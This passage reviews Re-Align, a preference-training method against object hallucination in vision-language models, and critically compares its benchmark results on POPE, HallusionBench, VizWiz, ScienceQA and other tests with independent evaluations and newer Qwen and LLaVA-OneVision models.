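The reported scores may also be slightly too high, because Xing and colleagues may have picked their final settings using some of their main tests. They compared settings for the similarity threshold and the visual loss on ScienceQA, TextVQA and POPE. This bias can't explain the whole gain on the random part of POPE, since scores there rose with all three thresholds.

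### What a higher POPE score means

The gain is smallest on the adversarial part for every model, although that part tests hallucination most directly.

LLaVA-v1.5-7B's gains of 15, 6 and 2 answers on the three parts of POPE may come from the model becoming readier to say yes. The parts ask largely the same questions about objects that are present and differ in the absent objects they add. A model that says yes more often will recognize more of the present objects and gain on every part. It will also accept more absent objects, especially plausible ones, which would cancel most of the gain on the adversarial part. The scores would also fit a real improvement that helps less with hard questions. The share of yes answers before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

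### HallusionBench

HallusionBench groups its questions so that a model can't do well by giving the same answer regardless of the image. Its question-pair accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for the different versions of the image.

On this measure, LLaVA-v1.5-7B rose from 10.33% to 11.21%, or from 47 to 51 of 455 pairs. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B rose from 62 to 63 pairs. Neither change is distinguishable from chance on these totals. Even if LLaVA-v1.5-7B still got all 47 of its original pairs right after training, a gain of four would not be statistically significant in a paired test.

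Accuracy over all the questions rose from 46.3% to 47.6% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a gain of about 15 of 1,129 questions. The Mistral model gained six questions. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing should score about 50%, and both models scored below that before and after training. Re-Align scored highest among the methods in the paper on this measure, but the models trained with it still hadn't learned to handle these images.

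### General ability and the alignment tax

Training against hallucination is of limited use if the model gets worse at everything else. Xing and colleagues therefore tested two models on general benchmarks. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about photographs they took. MM-Vet combines skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic, and MME has separate totals for perception and cognition.

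| Benchmark | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before → after | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 66.02 → 68.10 | 76.02 → 76.47 |
| TextVQA | 58.18 → 58.55 | 63.80 → 64.08 |
| MM-Vet | 31.6 → 32.1 | 47.6 → 48.3 |
| VizWiz | 50.03 → 50.06 | 59.85 → 57.27 |
| LLaVABench | 64.1 → 67.7 | 80.2 → 81.8 |
| MME, perception | 1510.28 → 1511.79 | 1494.22 → 1512.09 |
| MME, cognition | 357.85 → 367.50 | 323.92 → 318.93 |
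| MMBench | 64.60 → 64.69 | 69.33 → 69.42 |

LLaVA-v1.5-7B improved on all eight measures, but several of the improvements are negligible. The paper compares the methods by average rank, and Re-Align ranks first for both models. Ranks don't show how large the differences are. For example, with LLaVA-v1.5-7B on VizWiz, Re-Align ranks first by 0.02 points over SIMA and mDPO.

The clearest gain is on ScienceQA, where the reported scores are consistent with a test of 4,241 questions. LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 88 more of them correctly after training. The Mistral model answered 19 more after training on 11,000 images and 57 more after training on 16,000. This increase is encouraging for scaling up the method, but it is one comparison on one benchmark, and the paper doesn't show whether the extra images also helped on POPE or VizWiz.

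The clearest loss is on VizWiz, where the Mistral model dropped 2.58 points, more than it gained on any part of POPE. STIC, the only rival method tested on this model, lowered the score even further, to 54.21. On this evidence, a developer building an assistant for blind users would have good reason to prefer the untrained model.

Xing and colleagues attribute such drops to the alignment tax, the tendency of preference training to erode abilities a model already had. They acknowledge in the paper's limitations that Re-Align sometimes does worse than the untrained model. But the term describes the problem, not its cause, so it doesn't explain why VizWiz fell so much while TextVQA rose slightly, or why LLaVA-v1.5-7B lost nothing in the same tests. Training the Mistral model with only the text loss and repeating the VizWiz test would show whether the visual loss is responsible.

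For the other five models, the paper gives only POPE scores. Its evidence that Re-Align works across sizes and architectures therefore covers only yes-or-no questions about objects, and does not show whether those models got worse at other tasks.

### Tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues tested Re-Align on both sizes of LLaVA-v1.5. They developed a competing method, so they had some incentive to find only a modest improvement, but their tests cover long descriptions, which the original paper hardly examined. They also built a benchmark, Masked-Object-Hallucination (MOH), from about 800 photographs in which a mask hides an object typical of the scene. The model must say whether the object is visible and, in a separate task, describe the picture.

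| Measure (%) | 7B, untrained | 7B, Re-Align | 13B, untrained | 13B, Re-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a false object | 52.7 | 36.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5 | 26.8 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| MOH, says the hidden object is visible | 52.2 | 49.9 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| MOH, mentions the hidden object in a description | 68.6 | 49.0 | 67.9 | 51.1 |
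| VQAv2, accuracy | 78.5 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 76.3 |
| TextVQA, accuracy | 58.2 | 48.0 | 61.2 | 53.3 |
| ScienceQA, questions with an image | 66.8 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 69.0 |
| MM-Vet, score | 31.0 | 28.8 | 36.0 | 33.5 |

VQAv2 is a large test of short questions about everyday photographs. On the first four rows, lower is better.

After Re-Align training, about 50 fewer of the 7-billion-parameter model's 300 responses on Object HalBench contained false objects, a drop far too large to put down to chance. The same training added two correct answers on adversarial POPE, so POPE seems to miss most of what Re-Align does for this model. Xing and colleagues might have made a stronger case if they had tested longer answers.

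The larger model's AMBER result hardly changed, and its improvement on Object HalBench was less than half the smaller model's. But on MOH it became much less likely to say that a hidden object was visible, and it did better on that question than every other method in the comparison, including Yang and colleagues' own. This fits its larger gains on POPE, which also asks yes-or-no questions. However, the correct answer to MOH's visibility question is always "no", so a model can improve its score just by answering "no" more often.

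The drop in false objects on MOH descriptions probably also overstates the improvement. Yang and colleagues selected the photographs partly because untrained LLaVA-v1.5 models kept mentioning the hidden objects. When images are chosen because a model fails on them, that model will tend to look worse on them than a slightly different model, even one that is no better overall. Object HalBench and AMBER don't have this problem.

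Neither team shows how much detail the trained model leaves out. If Re-Align's descriptions mention fewer objects overall, they will also mention fewer objects that aren't in the image. AMBER's coverage score would show whether the descriptions leave out more objects, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

### Two sets of results that don't agree

The results on general benchmarks are harder to reconcile. The widest gap is on TextVQA, where the original paper reports a gain of 0.37 points for the smaller model and Yang and colleagues report a loss of 10.2.

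They took the rival methods from either published weights or published preference data, but didn't say which they used for Re-Align. If they retrained it, different settings could have damaged it. Their own runs used a learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of Re-Align's, and 64 records per update instead of 32. These settings are gentler, so they wouldn't obviously explain such a large drop.

The prompt may also explain the gap on TextVQA. LLaVA's usual TextVQA test gives the model a list of words that a text-recognition program found in the picture. If the untrained model received this list and the trained models didn't, that alone would create a gap. mDPO's score differs between the two papers by about as much as Re-Align's, which also points to a difference in testing. But a missing list wouldn't explain the loss of 6.6 points on VQAv2, where the usual test doesn't include one, so training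 may have caused some of the damage.

The two ScienceQA results could both be right. The original scores cover the full test, while Yang and colleagues counted only the 2,017 questions with an image and found no gain from Re-Align. If both results are right, the whole gain of 88 correct answers came from questions without an image. That would be odd for a method designed to make models use images, though it would fit the idea that the model learned by imitating GPT-4o mini's answers. This is only a possibility, because the two teams may have prompted the model differently. Xing and colleagues could check it by splitting their existing results into questions with and without images.

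Yang and colleagues probably copied their HallusionBench scores for Re-Align and mDPO from the original paper, so those scores aren't independent evidence. Re-Align scores 47.62 in both papers, and the mDPO scores also match to two decimals, but the scores for the untrained model differ, at 46.32 and 46.86.

Re-Align ranked slightly ahead of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model across all ten measures in the paper's main comparison, with an average rank of 6.35 against 6.50 (lower is better). At 13 billion parameters, Re-Align ranked behind the untrained model, at 5.94 against 4.75.

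### Newer models

LLaVA-v1.5 dates from 2023, LLaVA-v1.6 from early 2024 and Janus-Pro from January 2025. Researchers studying preference training have been slow to adopt newer models. Feng and colleagues still used the two LLaVA-v1.5 models in 2026, as did Yang and colleagues for their main experiments. Using the same models makes methods easier to compare, but a gain on a weak model may not carry over to a strong one.

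Yang and colleagues also give scores for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, before any preference training by them.

| Untrained model | TextVQA | ScienceQA, with images | MM-Vet | Object HalBench, false object (%) | MOH, says visible (%) | MOH, mentions in description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 58.2 | 66.8 | 31.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 | 14.3 | 11.5 | 58.0 |
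| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 88.6 | 72.0 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 47.0 |

Replacing LLaVA-v1.5-7B with a Qwen model of similar size reduces false objects far more than Re-Align does. Without Re-Align, Qwen2.5-VL mentions a false object in 15.0% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 36.2% for LLaVA after Re-Align. It also scores more than 20 points higher on ScienceQA. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL in early 2025 and has since released Qwen3-VL.

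POPE leaves little room to measure progress. In Li and colleagues' experiments with rejected images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.5 after DPO, about the same as the much older LLaVA models. Long descriptions would be a more informative test of retrieved pairs on a recent model. Qwen2.5-VL almost never says that a hidden object is visible when asked directly, but it still mentions the object in nearly half of its descriptions.

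Preference training can reduce these errors. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on pairs made from masked images and the model's own sentences, and its rate of false objects on Object HalBench fell from 15.0% to 2.8%. Its ScienceQA score stayed within 0.1 points, though its MM-Vet score fell by 2.2. This shows that a newer model can benefit from preference training, but not that pairs built from retrieved images would have the same effect.

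mDPO, which adds an anchor term to rDPO's two losses, has also worked on LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 model. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* reports mDPO's HallusionBench accuracies with generated and with edited second images.

| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Generated images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.84 | 53.84 |
| DPO | 57.95 | 63.34 |
| mDPO | 63.21 | 63.90 |

These gains of up to ten points are much larger than Re-Align's 1.3 on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, although the two papers may score the benchmark differently. The visual loss and anchor added more than five points to DPO with generated images, but with edited images DPO did nearly as well without them, perhaps because the edited pairs already forced the model to attend to small visual details. The value of a visual loss can therefore depend heavily on the text pairs used with it, which matters for Re-Align because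 its text pairs also differ in only a few words.

Training also had a downside for the newer model, LLaVA-OneVision. Both of its scores on R-Bench, which tests how well a model copes with distorted images, fell after training with DPO, mDPO and three other methods, on both kinds of data. With mDPO and generated images, for example, one score fell from 66.16 to 63.03. Only the method proposed in the paper, which trains on two images at once, avoided the loss, and only with edited images.

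Results were less encouraging in the closest test of retrieved images on a newer model. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL usually did worse when trained with similar photographs as the rejected images than with plain DPO, though their experiments left out Re-Align's similarity test.

A newer model would also need chosen responses of higher quality. GPT-4o mini wrote the chosen responses for Re-Align, and it was a strong teacher for LLaVA-v1.5. A recent model may already describe photographs about as well as GPT-4o mini does, and training it to prefer GPT-4o mini's answers could make it worse. A developer can easily use a different model to write the responses, but would then have to rebuild the dataset.
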